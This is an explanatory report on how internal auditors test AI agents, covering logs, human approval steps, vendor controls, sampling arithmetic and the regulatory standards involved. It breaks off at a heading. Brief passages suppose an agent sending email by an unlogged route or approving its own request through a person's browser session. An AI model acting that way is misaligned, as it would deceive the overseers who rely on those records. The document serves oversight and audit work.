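# Internal Audit of AI Systems: Testing Logs, Vendor Controls and Human Oversight

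## What is internal audit, and what does it check in an AI system?

Internal audit is the part of an organisation that checks whether the organisation's safeguards work and reports its findings to the board. Its staff do not run the processes they examine. Listed companies, banks and public bodies commonly have one. For most of its history, internal audit has examined money, contracts and access to computer systems. It now has to examine AI too, because organisations have begun to let AI systems write, decide and act on their behalf.

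Suppose a firm lets an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions through software tools) handle its customer correspondence. The agent reads incoming mail, looks up orders and drafts replies. An outside vendor supplies the AI. Management has told the board that the system logs every action the agent takes, that the firm vetted the vendor before signing, and that a person approves every email before it goes to anyone outside the firm.

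All three claims may be true, but so far the board has only management's word for them. To check the first, someone has to compare the log with a record that the agent and its operators do not write, such as the mail server's. Checking the second means finding out what the vetting covered and whether the vendor has changed the model since. Checking the third means establishing that a person approved each email and would have noticed a bad one. Somebody inside the firm needs the access, time and independence to do this work.

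### Three lines and a board

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, uses its Three Lines Model to describe where internal audit fits in an organisation. The first line is the people who deliver a product or service and manage its risks from day to day. In the firm, that is the customer-service team that runs the agent and approves its emails. The second line is the specialists in compliance, security or risk who advise, monitor and challenge the first line. They write the rule that a person must approve outgoing mail, and they decide what vetting a vendor needs. Internal audit is the third line, and it tests the work of the other two. On 8 July 2026 the IIA replaced its earlier paper on the model with a new statement. According to Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, the revision kept this structure and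 expanded the guidance on accountability, independence and coordination.

Second-line staff also run tests, but internal audit differs in answering to the board. In the 2020 edition of the model, the IIA held that second-line roles are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines, because their advice and challenge form part of management's decisions. The board hires and dismisses the chief audit executive (the head of internal audit), approves the audit plan, provides the resources and meets the chief audit executive without managers present. Auditors need free access to people, records and data, and they must decline to give assurance (an independent opinion that something works) on anything they recently ran. If the firm's chief audit executive had designed the email approval step last spring, the board would have to find a qualified outsider to test it.

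The IIA acknowledges that no general rule requires every organisation to have an internal audit function. A firm without one has to get its assurance from management's reports and from outsiders, who are usually examining other matters.

### What outside checks cover

An external auditor is an outside accountant who gives an opinion on a company's financial statements. In Britain, that opinion does not cover the company's controls in general, though people often assume it does. For periods that began on or after 1 January 2026, boards that report under the UK Corporate Governance Code must declare whether their material controls, operational and compliance as well as financial, are effective. *Mythbuster* (2026), from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK regulator of auditors, makes clear that the external auditor need not test those controls. The auditor reads the declaration and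 considers whether it conflicts with the accounts or with anything found in the audit. If the firm's board counts email approval as a material control and declares it effective, the external auditor's signature provides very little evidence that the control works.

An outside body issues a certificate after comparing a company's arrangements with a published standard. AI developers often hold security certifications to ISO standards, or a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, note that developers usually display these on public "trust centre" pages. A customer can learn something useful from these documents about how the vendor guards its data, but not whether the customer's own staff read the emails they approve.

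In a model evaluation, researchers test the model itself. METR, an independent research organisation, looks for dangerous capabilities, and Apollo Research has tested models for deception. These tests don't cover how a firm uses the model, so a firm could connect a model that does well in all of them to a mailbox that nobody watches.

Gomez and colleagues sort the possible subjects of an internal audit at an AI developer into three levels, which also suit a firm that only buys AI. At the model level, auditors check what the model does and whether its safeguards hold. At the system level, they check access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response. At the governance level, they check who decides, who oversees and who can overrule. Gomez and colleagues judge that model-level audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities but go out of date fastest, because users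 find new ways around the safeguards and developers change the models. These judgments are plausible but based on reasoning, not measurements. For a firm that buys AI, the log belongs to the system level, and the rules on approval and vetting vendors belong mostly to governance. At the model level, the firm depends largely on its vendor.

Standard 9.5 of the IIA's professional standards, which appears in The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), requires the chief audit executive to coordinate with other assurance providers and to consider relying on their work. An auditor who is considering whether to rely on a certificate first has to find out what it covers.

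### Design and operation

A control is a measure meant to prevent or detect a harm, such as the log, the vetting of the vendor or the approval step. Auditors assess each control's design effectiveness, which is whether it would work if people carried it out as written. They separately assess its operating effectiveness, which is whether people did carry it out that way, and whether it worked, over a given period.

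The answers can differ widely for the approval step. The firm's written procedure is sound. The software holds each draft until a trained reviewer has read it alongside the customer's file and released it, and nobody may turn on automatic sending without written consent from the compliance department. An auditor reads the procedure, watches a reviewer handle one email and finds nothing wrong, so the control passes on design.

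The auditor then checks the mail server, which shows 4,000 emails sent from the agent's address during the quarter, and picks 60 at random. The system has a record of a reviewer's approval for 54 of them. The other six all went out on the same weekend, after a supervisor with a backlog had turned on automatic sending without asking compliance. By Monday morning, 380 emails had been sent without review. The control failed in operation, and management's statement that a person approves every email was false for nearly one email in ten, although everyone who made it may have believed it.

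The review can also fail when reviewers do it diligently. If they see only the draft and never the customer's file, they have no way to spot an email that quotes another customer's order, even if they check each of the 4,000 before approving it.

A less obvious operating failure occurs when the reviewer approves every email without reading any of them. The record looks perfect, so an auditor who only counts approvals will miss the problem and has to measure what reviewers catch.

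The period an audit covers matters as much as the test it uses. Under the UK Code, boards declare whether their material controls are effective as at the balance sheet date. A firm whose approvals lapsed in October and resumed in November could declare its controls effective as at 31 December, even though the Code also expects its board to monitor controls during the year. An auditor who tests whether the controls operated throughout the year would report the lapse.

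### What the profession requires

Internal auditors who follow the IIA work under its Global Internal Audit Standards, which took effect on 9 January 2025 (IIA, 2025). The Standards contain little about AI specifically. They require internal audit to assess whether the organisation identifies, manages and reports its significant risks, including technology risks. *How IA should approach providing assurance over AI* (2026), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), points out that the Standards do not require internal audit to validate AI models technically. It argues that most AI risk lies in governance, accountability and human oversight, with little in the code, and that auditors should begin with those three areas.

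That is good advice about where to begin. It also rightly warns that a policy does nothing to reduce risk if staff ignore it. But an auditor who examined only governance would never find out whether the firm's log is complete, because checking this requires someone who can pull two sets of records and match them.

The IIA publishes Topical Requirements alongside its Standards, each a minimum list of matters to assess when an audit covers a given subject. According to the IIA's *What are Topical Requirements?*, they are mandatory for assurance work whenever the auditor's risk assessment identifies the subject as relevant, even if it comes up halfway through an audit of something else. The IIA only recommends them for advisory work. Auditors may leave out an item that does not apply, but they must record the reason and keep the record. The profession enforces the requirements through periodic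 quality reviews, in which assessors check an audit function's files for conformance.

The IIA had issued four Topical Requirements by the spring of 2026, and none deals with AI. AI was also missing from the 2026 timetable that Seeuws (2026), the IIA's vice president for standards and guidance, presented in *IPPF Update* in March. The existing requirements would apply to an audit of the firm's agent through the parts of the agent they cover. *From Principles to Practice* (2026), from the accounting firm UHY, gives 5 February 2026 as the date the cybersecurity requirement took effect and 15 December 2026 as the date for the one on organisational behaviour. The IIA's *Third-Party Topical Requirement* (2025), in force since 15 September 2026, covers the vendor. The IIA's *Organizational Resilience Topical Requirement* (2026) takes effect on 30 April 2027.

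These requirements all concern the "design and implementation" of controls, where implementation means that someone has put the control in place. The FRC lists operating effectiveness as a third thing to test, separate from design and implementation. An auditor could therefore meet the wording of the third-party requirement by confirming that the firm has a vetting procedure and has put it to use, without any evidence that anyone kept it up during the year. The requirements are a minimum, and a careful auditor will do more.

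The IIA's *Artificial intelligence in internal auditing* describes the institute's Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework as practical guidance for assessing an organisation's AI strategy, the maturity of its AI governance and its AI risks. The framework is advisory, since the IIA counts only the Standards and the Topical Requirements as mandatory. IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) reported in August that the IIA had recently added support tools, and the IIA's *AI Framework Support Tools* lists four questionnaires. One helps audit committees judge whether the internal audit plan gives AI enough attention, and another helps enterprise risk managers assess how management handles AI risk. The other two are for internal auditors, one on the board's oversight of AI and one on management's risks and controls.

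Questionnaires are a sensible way to find out which controls are supposed to exist. But the answers are people's accounts of their own work, and the firm's managers would presumably give the auditor the same three answers they gave the board.

### COSO's guidance on generative AI

Auditors also need criteria for judging controls, and many take them from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission. Five American-based accounting and audit associations, including the IIA, sponsor this private body. Its *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* of 2013 divides internal control into five components and 17 principles. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), published on 23 February, applies those principles to systems that generate text, images or code. KPMG (2026) cautions readers to distinguish this kind of guidance on using COSO's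 frameworks from the frameworks themselves, which go through a formal issuing process.

The central idea is that a generative system's output should be treated as a claim that needs evidence, because it can be wrong and still sound confident. How much human checking a claim needs should depend on the risk. COSO asks organisations to keep enough records for an investigation, such as prompts, outputs, system messages, the model version, its parameters and the plugins in use. It also asks them to reassess risk when a vendor changes a model, and to separate the people who can change the system's settings from those who approve its output. The firm lacked this separation, since the supervisor who approved emails could also turn on automatic sending.

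COSO also advises separate evaluations alongside routine monitoring, including simulated attacks and reviews of how well people operate a control. An internal auditor who meets resistance to testing the firm's reviewers can cite this advice.

One of COSO's cases closely resembles the firm's. An AI assistant drafted customer emails that sometimes contained internal jargon and unpublished product plans. The organisation responded with filters, mandatory human review of every draft before sending, and monitoring for sensitive content. COSO presents these as controls that reinforce one another, but gives no figures for how many leaks the reviewers stopped afterwards. The firm's management claims that it already has human review in place.

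For financial reporting, COSO treats an organisation as relying on the AI if a manager approves an accounting entry after looking only at the AI's output, but not if the manager redoes the match for every item or a sample. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who reads a fluent draft and approves it without opening the order file has checked only the prose and is relying on the AI for the facts.

### What European law adds

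The law will soon require controls for some AI systems that are voluntary for others. The EU's AI Act requires those who supply and use "high-risk" systems to keep logs and provide human oversight, among other duties. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers (*The National Law Review*, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). An agent that answers ordinary customer email would normally fall outside both groups, so the firm's three statements are mostly voluntary promises. That would change if the firm used the same agent to sort job applications.

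Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models can choose to sign a different text, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Commitment 8 concerns systemic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale. As Gomez and colleagues describe it, a signatory must define, allocate and document responsibility for assessing whether its ways of identifying, reducing and monitoring such risk are adequate. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The Code doesn't specify who does the assessment. Gomez and colleagues propose internal audit, and much of their paper covers how a developer might staff and schedule it. If the firm's agent runs on a signatory's model, the assessment goes to the developer's board, and the firm has no right under commitment 8 to read it.

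## How does an auditor turn a statement about an AI system into a test?

Management's statement that a person approves every email before it leaves the firm is too vague to test because it doesn't specify what counts as approval, which emails it covers or which months it applies to. If the auditor finds an email that nobody approved, a manager can reply that it was an automatic acknowledgement, that the supervisor had cleared the whole batch, or that the rule changed in May. Any of these replies may be honest, but the auditor has nothing to check them against because nobody wrote down beforehand what the statement meant.

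Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, offers a way to write it down. On this definition, a claim about an agent is auditable when it specifies four things before anyone opens a record:

- the policy that the agent's actions must meet, and its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them;
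- the decision rule, meaning which findings would confirm the claim and which would refute it.

The statement "Our agent is safe" fails this definition before an auditor looks at any records. Much of the method is established practice. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than audits of past accounts, already requires practitioners to consider whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable before they accept a job. Knowing who wrote the evidence matters more with agents. A company's payments leave records at its bank even if the bookkeeper is dishonest, but an agent's actions may be recorded only in a log written by the agent's own software.

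For the firm's email agent, the auditor might define the claim by a policy, a set of actions and a set of records. The policy is version 2 of the approval procedure, under which a trained reviewer must release each draft before the software sends it. The actions are all emails sent from the agent's address to outside addresses during the quarter. The records are the mail server's delivery log, which the IT department exports, and the approval record and history of settings changes, which the drafting software writes. The records support the claim only if they show that every delivered email was released before it was sent, and a single email without an earlier release contradicts it.

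The test leaves out part of the procedure, which also tells the reviewer to read the draft alongside the customer's file. None of those records shows whether the reviewer did so. The order system may record who opened which file and when, so the auditor can look for evidence there. If it doesn't, the auditor has to tell the board that the test covers releases and not reading. Some narrowing is unavoidable, but board members will remember the original statement and should know what the test leaves out.

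### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao's decision rule gives one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one action in scope broke the policy. It is supported if the records show that they captured every action in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

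One unapproved email contradicts the claim that every email was approved, however many others were approved. Supporting the claim is much harder, and Zhao proves why with two imagined histories. Suppose the auditor reads only the agent's own log, which lists two emails, both approved. In one history, the agent sent only those two. In the other, it also sent a third, unapproved email and left it out of the log. The claim is true in the first history and false in the second, but the log is the same in both, so any verdict except "undecidable" would be wrong in one of them. A delivery log from a mail server outside the agent's control lets the auditor tell the two histories apart, because the third email appears there.

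The proof depends on three assumptions that an auditor should check. The independent record must be accurate, the people and software under audit must never invent actions, though they may leave some out, and an approval logged for a signed-in account must have come from the account's holder. The last assumption looks the weakest, because colleagues share passwords and an agent working inside a person's logged-in browser might be able to approve its own request.

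The "undecidable" verdict also gives operators an incentive to lose logs, because an auditor cannot return "contradicted" for emails whose log is missing. Zhao's answer is for the auditor to report the lost log as a finding separate from the verdict. The board could also bar management from repeating an undecidable claim, since whoever makes a statement is responsible for keeping the evidence for it.

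### One claim through five sets of records

Zhao applies the method to another firm that also tells people "a person approves every external email", using records invented for teaching. The firm's agent reads one folder of documents, summarises it and emails documents out. Zhao narrows the statement to emails with attachments that the agent sent to outside addresses in March 2026. Each email had to meet version 3 of a policy called P-7.

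P-7 requires a grant, a permission that a separate system, the authorisation server, issues and records. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email is sent. The grant must name the recipient and include the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if the file does. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve them together. The auditor has three records, each written by a different system: the agent's log, the authorisation server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through.

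At first the auditor has only the settings. They include an approval step, but they let the agent email any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. The excess permission is worth reporting. But the settings show only what the agent could do, so the auditor can't yet tell whether the claim about March is true.

The auditor next checks the records for an email of 4 March. The authorisation server logged a person's approval for a particular recipient and hash at 10:02:11. Three seconds later, the agent logged an entry citing that approval. A second after that, the gateway logged delivery to the same recipient, with a matching hash that it had computed itself. This email met P-7, but the auditor still needs to match the records for the rest of the month's emails in the same way.

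An email of 6 March contradicts the March claim, and no later evidence can change that. The agent sent the email, with an attachment, to a press address, and the gateway's record confirms delivery. The agent's log shows that someone confirmed the action in the chat window, but it contains no reference to a grant. The authorisation server's log is complete for the period in which anyone could have issued a grant, and it contains none that covers this email.

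The completeness of the server's log matters a great deal here. Another email's entry in the agent's log also lacks a grant, but a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour. A grant may have existed, and the missing records are not evidence of a violation, so the verdict on that email is undecidable.

In the last set, the agent's log has a valid digital signature and lists three emails with attachments, while the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The signature authenticates the entries in the log but doesn't show that the log is complete. The agent may have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor can't tell which until another record identifies the sender.

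Even without the press email, the March claim would have lacked support until the auditor matched every delivery to a grant. Zhao says the method is untested and proposes testing it by planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some fields and logs, and measuring how often auditors reach the right verdict and how long they take. Until someone runs this trial, the case for the method rests on its logic and its similarity to what auditors already do.

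### What a click in the agent's window proves

The press email is the instructive one, because somebody apparently did click "confirm". A manager could reasonably ask why that isn't approval.

The logged click doesn't prove that a person agreed to that recipient and that file. The agent's own interface recorded the click, so the only evidence that it happened comes from the system being audited. The log entry also holds a recipient, a hash and a confirmation, but it doesn't show what was on the screen at that moment. The person may have confirmed a summary that left out the address, or a draft whose attachment changed afterwards. The gateway can prove that the email went out as logged, but not what the person agreed to. A grant links the person, the address and the hash, because the authorisation server records all three before the email leaves, in a log that the agent does not write.

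Zhao quotes a September 2026 draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. According to the draft, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The draft is a work in progress and creates no legal duty, so a firm has to put the requirement into its own policy, as P-7 does. The verdict therefore doesn't show that the user didn't intend to send the email, or who is legally responsible for it. Even a perfect grant wouldn't show that the user had read the attachment.

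The easiest fix is to have the gateway check for a valid grant before it delivers anything. The gateway would then stop an email that has no valid grant, rather than leaving the auditor to check for one months later. This would also have caught the firm's weekend of automatic sending, provided the supervisor had no control over the gateway.

### Claims about versions, rules and test scores

Zhao applies the same approach to other common claims by firms. To test "the deployed agent is the one we documented", an auditor compares the identifiers in the agent's run records (the model, the definitions of its tools, the version of the approval step) with those in the documents. "The agent follows our policy" is harder to test. An auditor can check records against a rule about recipients, but log fields can't show whether the agent obeyed a rule such as "disclose no identifying information", so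 someone has to read the emails.

An auditor who hears that a safety filter "scored 0.65" should ask what a trivial method would have scored on the same data, and which version of the filter was tested. Zhao's example comes from a benchmark, built by the same researchers, for tools that flag agents with more permissions than their tasks need. Scores range from 0 to 1, and both misses and false alarms lower them. One set of rules scores 0.654 over 1,187 agent configurations, while a rule that flags every configuration scores 0.601. The set of rules beats the flag-everything rule on four of the six data sources and falls slightly behind it on the other two.

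### Asking, observing, inspecting and redoing

Matching records is one way to test a control, and some ways give much stronger evidence than others. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, ranks them in *AS 2201*, its standard for audits of controls over financial reporting. The weakest is asking people, followed by observing them, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control, which means doing the work again and comparing the results. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. The standard does not bind internal auditors, but its ranking suits their work.

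At the firm, asking means hearing from the supervisor that reviewers approve every email. Observing means sitting beside a reviewer for an hour, which shows only how the reviewer behaves when an auditor is present. Inspecting means pulling the approval records for 60 emails, which is how the auditor found the weekend of automatic sending. To re-perform the control, the auditor takes a set of approved emails, opens the customer's file for each and decides independently whether the email should have been sent. Of these methods, only re-performance has a chance of exposing a reviewer who approves everything unread. If the agent made few mistakes in that set, though, the auditor will need to plant errors to measure what reviewers catch.

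The PCAOB ranks tests by the evidence they "ordinarily" produce, and AI agents are one reason the ranking may not always hold. Inspection gives stronger evidence when the document comes from someone with no stake in the answer. Reading a log that the agent's own software wrote is closer to asking than to inspecting. Re-performance is also harder to interpret, because a generative model can give different answers to the same input. If the auditor reruns the agent on a customer's email and gets a different draft, the original isn't necessarily wrong. The auditor should redo the reviewer's check against the customer's file, and use reruns only to find out how much the drafts vary.

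The PCAOB and Zhao also disagree about what one exception means. Under AS 2201, a control can be effective even if it sometimes deviates. So an auditor who finds a single unapproved email among 4,000 may have to report that management's statement was false and that the control is still effective. Both findings are useful to a board. The cause of an exception matters more than the number of exceptions. If an email went out because any supervisor can switch off the approval step, the problem is serious even if it happened only once, whereas a single email that slipped through in a software crash is a minor problem.

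COSO expects the definition of a control failure to change for generative AI, with organisations setting tolerances on several measures, such as accuracy and data leakage, instead of a single pass or fail. That would improve on a statement that says "every", as long as management sets the tolerances before it sees the results. For example, a firm could keep, and an auditor could test, a statement that reviewers release at least 99.5% of emails and that no email goes out with another customer's data in it.

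### When auditors redid a regulator's work

A New York State audit of a city agency is a public example of re-performance. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent bias audit of the tool, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on that enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the report number as 2024-N-6.

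The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Both DLA Piper, a law firm, and Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, count potential violations rather than companies, so one company may account for several. Timko and Schmidt, who write for a consultancy that works on such audits, report that the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and the public posting.

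If all 17 hold up, the department's reviewers missed at least 16. The department declined to investigate the 17 fully, so they remain the judgement of one set of reviewers against another's. Re-performance shows that two people reached different answers from the same documents, but someone still has to work out who was right and why they differed. The Comptroller's auditors used other methods to explain the difference, and found that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it judged possible violations.

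The auditors also called the complaints line to test it. Three-quarters of their test calls about hiring tools never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The test calls undercut that reply, because the department had received few complaints through a line that was losing most of them. Under AS 2201, which covers financial audits, an absence of errors does not show that a control works, and the auditor must test the control directly. Likewise, a firm cannot prove that its email reviewers are careful by pointing out that it gets few customer complaints.

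The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It turned down proposals for research into why so few people complain and for a process to find violations that nobody has complained about.

The 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that had identified companies with published bias audits. This excluded employers that ignored the law and published nothing, so the result can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole city.

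### How many cases are enough?

Redoing a reviewer's work takes time, so the auditor usually does it for a sample and has to know how much a clean sample, one with no control failures, proves. If the control fails in a share p of all cases, the chance that n randomly drawn cases are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5% or more, the chance that 59 cases are all clean is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%. An auditor who finds no failures in 59 random cases can therefore rule out a failure rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% or more at the same confidence takes 299 clean cases.

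| Clean cases, no failures | Failure rate ruled out at 95% confidence | Chance of a clean sample if 1% of cases fail |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 59 | 5% | 55% |
| 299 | 1% | 5% |

The sample size of 30 is customary. Wolters Kluwer's *Sampling theory* gives it as the usual sample for a control that runs daily or more often, with eight for a weekly control and two for a monthly one. Wolters Kluwer sells audit software and has an interest in making sampling look old-fashioned, but the arithmetic supports its doubts about sampling. At the audited firm, 380 of 4,000 emails (9.5%) went out unreviewed during the quarter. A random sample of 30 would have had about a 5% chance of including none of them. A sample of 60, the size the auditor drew, had about a 0.25% chance.

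An auditor who finds one failure can't keep drawing cases until the rate looks acceptable. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% with one failure allowed takes 93 cases, and the auditor has to choose that plan before seeing any results.

An ordinary sample cannot show that every email was approved before it went out. If one of the 4,000 emails went out unapproved, a sample of 60 would have a 1.5% chance of including it, and the auditor would need to check 3,800 to have a 95% chance. A short program can match all 4,000 deliveries against all the releases, so the auditor does not need to sample approvals. The auditor can save sampling for questions that need a person's judgement, such as whether the reply was right.

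### Why the arithmetic breaks for AI

The formula needs cases drawn at random from a single, fixed population. AI systems make that harder to arrange than it sounds.

An AI agent's errors often share a cause. When a person mistypes an order number, the next order is usually fine, but an agent that misreads the refund rule for one product is likely to misread it for every customer who asks. These clustered errors are easy to miss in a sample drawn in blocks, as a busy auditor tends to do, but they don't affect the reliability of a sample drawn at random across the whole quarter. Suppose the approval step fails completely on nine days out of 90 and the email volume is the same every day. Sixty emails picked at random from the quarter would include no failures about once in 500 tries. Sixty emails taken from three days, 20 from each, would include no failures 73% of the time, because the auditor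 has in effect sampled only three days.

Even a proper random sample can miss a small cluster of harmful errors. If the misread refund rule affects 40 emails out of 4,000, a sample of 60 has a 55% chance of including none of them, even though all 40 customers got a wrong answer. To catch such clusters, the auditor first considers what could cause errors, then draws a separate sample from each group of cases that might fail for the same reason, such as a product line, a language or a type of document. In a COSO illustration, a legal team used AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. Accuracy was high on clean files but dropped sharply on scanned faxes. A sample of mostly clean files would have shown high overall accuracy despite the errors on faxes.

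An auditor who asks the agent one test question 59 times and gets 59 good answers has learnt something about how it handles that question, but very little about how it handles others.

The auditor also has to treat each version of the system as a separate population. If the vendor replaces the model three-quarters of the way through the quarter, a random sample of 60 emails contains about 15 from the new one. Fifteen clean cases rule out only failure rates of 18% or more. The auditor needs a fresh sample of 59 to make the 5% statement about the new model, and another if the firm then rewrites the agent's instructions. Before sampling, the auditor should get the dates of every change to the model, the prompt and the documents the agent consults. In COSO's contract example, an update to the vendor's text-recognition software degraded the results, quarterly monitoring caught the problem, and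 the team reversed the update within 24 hours. With quarterly checks, though, a bad update could run for up to three months before anyone notices.

A system's behaviour can go wrong without any change to its software, and a version history would not show the problem. In another of COSO's cases, an accounting process estimated expenses from past invoices. When a supplier moved from monthly to quarterly billing, the process stopped recording the monthly cost.

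This matters most for a shortcut that auditors have long used with automated controls. Ordinary software isn't prone to human lapses, so under AS 2201 an external auditor can test a fully automated control once and rely on the result in later years without repeating the test. The auditor must verify that the control has not changed and keep testing the firm's controls over program changes, access and computer operations. According to the standard, this approach is especially effective for purchased software that the vendor does not let the customer alter.

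An AI model that a vendor supplies over the internet is close to the opposite case. The vendor can change it without the customer's involvement, it may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and its accuracy depends on what customers ask. The PCAOB's conditions exclude it. Deloitte, commenting on COSO's guidance, says that "set-and-forget" does not work for generative AI and calls for continuous monitoring instead. Management is responsible for that monitoring, and internal audit tests it as one more control.

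The shortcut still works for the parts of the system that contain no AI. At the firm, the rule that holds a draft until a reviewer clicks "release" is ordinary software. The auditor can test it once, then confirm each quarter that nobody has changed its code or the setting that switches it off. To test the drafts and the reviewers' judgement of them, the auditor needs new samples each time.

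## What should an AI system's log record, and how can an auditor tell if it was changed?

An AI system's log is the automatic record of what the system received, produced and did. An auditor depends on it to match 4,000 deliveries against 4,000 releases, or to split a sample at the date the vendor changed the model. The log must hold enough detail to answer the auditor's questions, and it must not have been altered since the system wrote it.

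Suppose a customer complains in December that the firm's AI agent sent her another customer's delivery address in October. The agent may have looked up the wrong order, or requested the right one and received the wrong file. A reviewer may also have pasted the address into the reply while correcting something else. Each cause needs a different fix, and the auditor can tell them apart only if the log recorded the agent's request, the file it received and any edits the reviewer made.

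| The log should hold | What the auditor can establish from it |
|---|---|
| Time, and the account that started the run | Which run produced the email, and for whom |
| Versions of the model, its instructions and its tools | Whether the vendor or the firm had just changed something |
| Input, including every file the agent retrieved | Whether the model received the other customer's address |
| Tool calls with their arguments and results | Whether the agent asked for the wrong order or the order system returned it |
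| Output, as the model produced it | Whether the draft already contained the address |
| Approval: who gave it, when, and what the screen showed | Whether the reviewer could have seen the mistake |
| Override: the reviewer's text beside the original | Whether the reviewer introduced the mistake |
| Errors and retries | Whether a failed lookup left the agent working from old data |

The log should record the arguments of each tool call as well as the call itself. An entry showing that the agent used its "look up order" tool is of little help without the order number.

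*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar list for agents. It separately records the action the model proposed, the command the software ran, and what changed as a result. It also records which rules the action was checked against, and who asked whom when one agent passes work to another. Its approval entry includes the prompt the approver saw, which was missing in Zhao's example of the email to a press address. The paper recommends that this entry also carry a cryptographic signature tying the approver to that specific action.

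These logs leave out the model's written reasoning. It varies between models and versions, it can expose private information, and some providers' contracts may forbid customers to log it. The omission matters little to an auditor testing whether an email met the approval policy, but it removes a clue for someone investigating why the agent picked the wrong order.

A log's format affects how quickly people can use it. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in artificial logs and searched for them. A keyword search of a plain log for the safety check on one action returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search on a dedicated field returned only the correct one. The researchers created both the failures and the queries, and compared their design with nothing better than plain text, so the results don't show how it would perform against a mature commercial tool. Still, the results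 give an auditor good reason to ask for an export with separate fields.

### Logs that leave out the words

Many firms get their AI logs from a software supplier, which decides what the logs contain. Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant built into its office software, sends its audit records to a compliance portal called Purview. Microsoft says each record shows who used Copilot, when and where, and refers to the files it opened to produce the answer. The records omit the wording of the conversation, as CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026) warned administrators in June. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft says the audit log holds only an identifier for the transcript, and a separate Purview tool "attempts to retrieve" the text.

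The omission is deliberate. Soto's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* compares it to how the same audit log leaves out the subject lines and bodies of emails. Prompts can contain confidential or personal information, and if the log held their full text, an attacker who took over an administrator's account could collect all of it. Investigators with special permissions can get the text through eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for legal searches.

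So even if a manager is right to tell the auditor "we log every Copilot interaction," the auditor may still be unable to find out what Copilot wrote. For the misdirected address, the audit record could show that the agent opened the wrong customer's file, but not whether the address was in the draft or the reviewer added it.

The auditor therefore has to check the transcripts separately, because they have their own settings. Microsoft explains that administrators can turn off audit logs in Purview and can set retention policies that keep no message text. An identifier in the audit log may then point to a transcript that no longer exists. Firms that use non-Microsoft AI tools should also check that pay-as-you-go billing is turned on, because Microsoft supplies Purview logs for those tools only to customers who have enabled it.

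### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has three provisions on logs, all limited to high-risk systems and subject to the postponed application dates. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be built so that it can record events automatically over its lifetime. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, lists three purposes for these records: spotting risks and substantial changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. The Act prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

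Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) also cites this minimum. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system, for logs under their control. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can set a different period.

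Article 12 leaves much of the log's design to the provider. It doesn't specify whether a log must contain the text of prompts and answers, and, as Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, it doesn't require any cryptographic protection against tampering.

A firm that relies on default settings can fall short of the six-month minimum. According to *Control 3.1*, a guide to Microsoft's audit settings, Purview keeps Copilot interaction records for 180 days unless the customer creates a longer policy. Six calendar months last 181 to 184 days. If a firm used a Copilot agent to screen job applicants and relied on these records as its logs, the default would delete each record one to four days too early.

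### Two standards on the way

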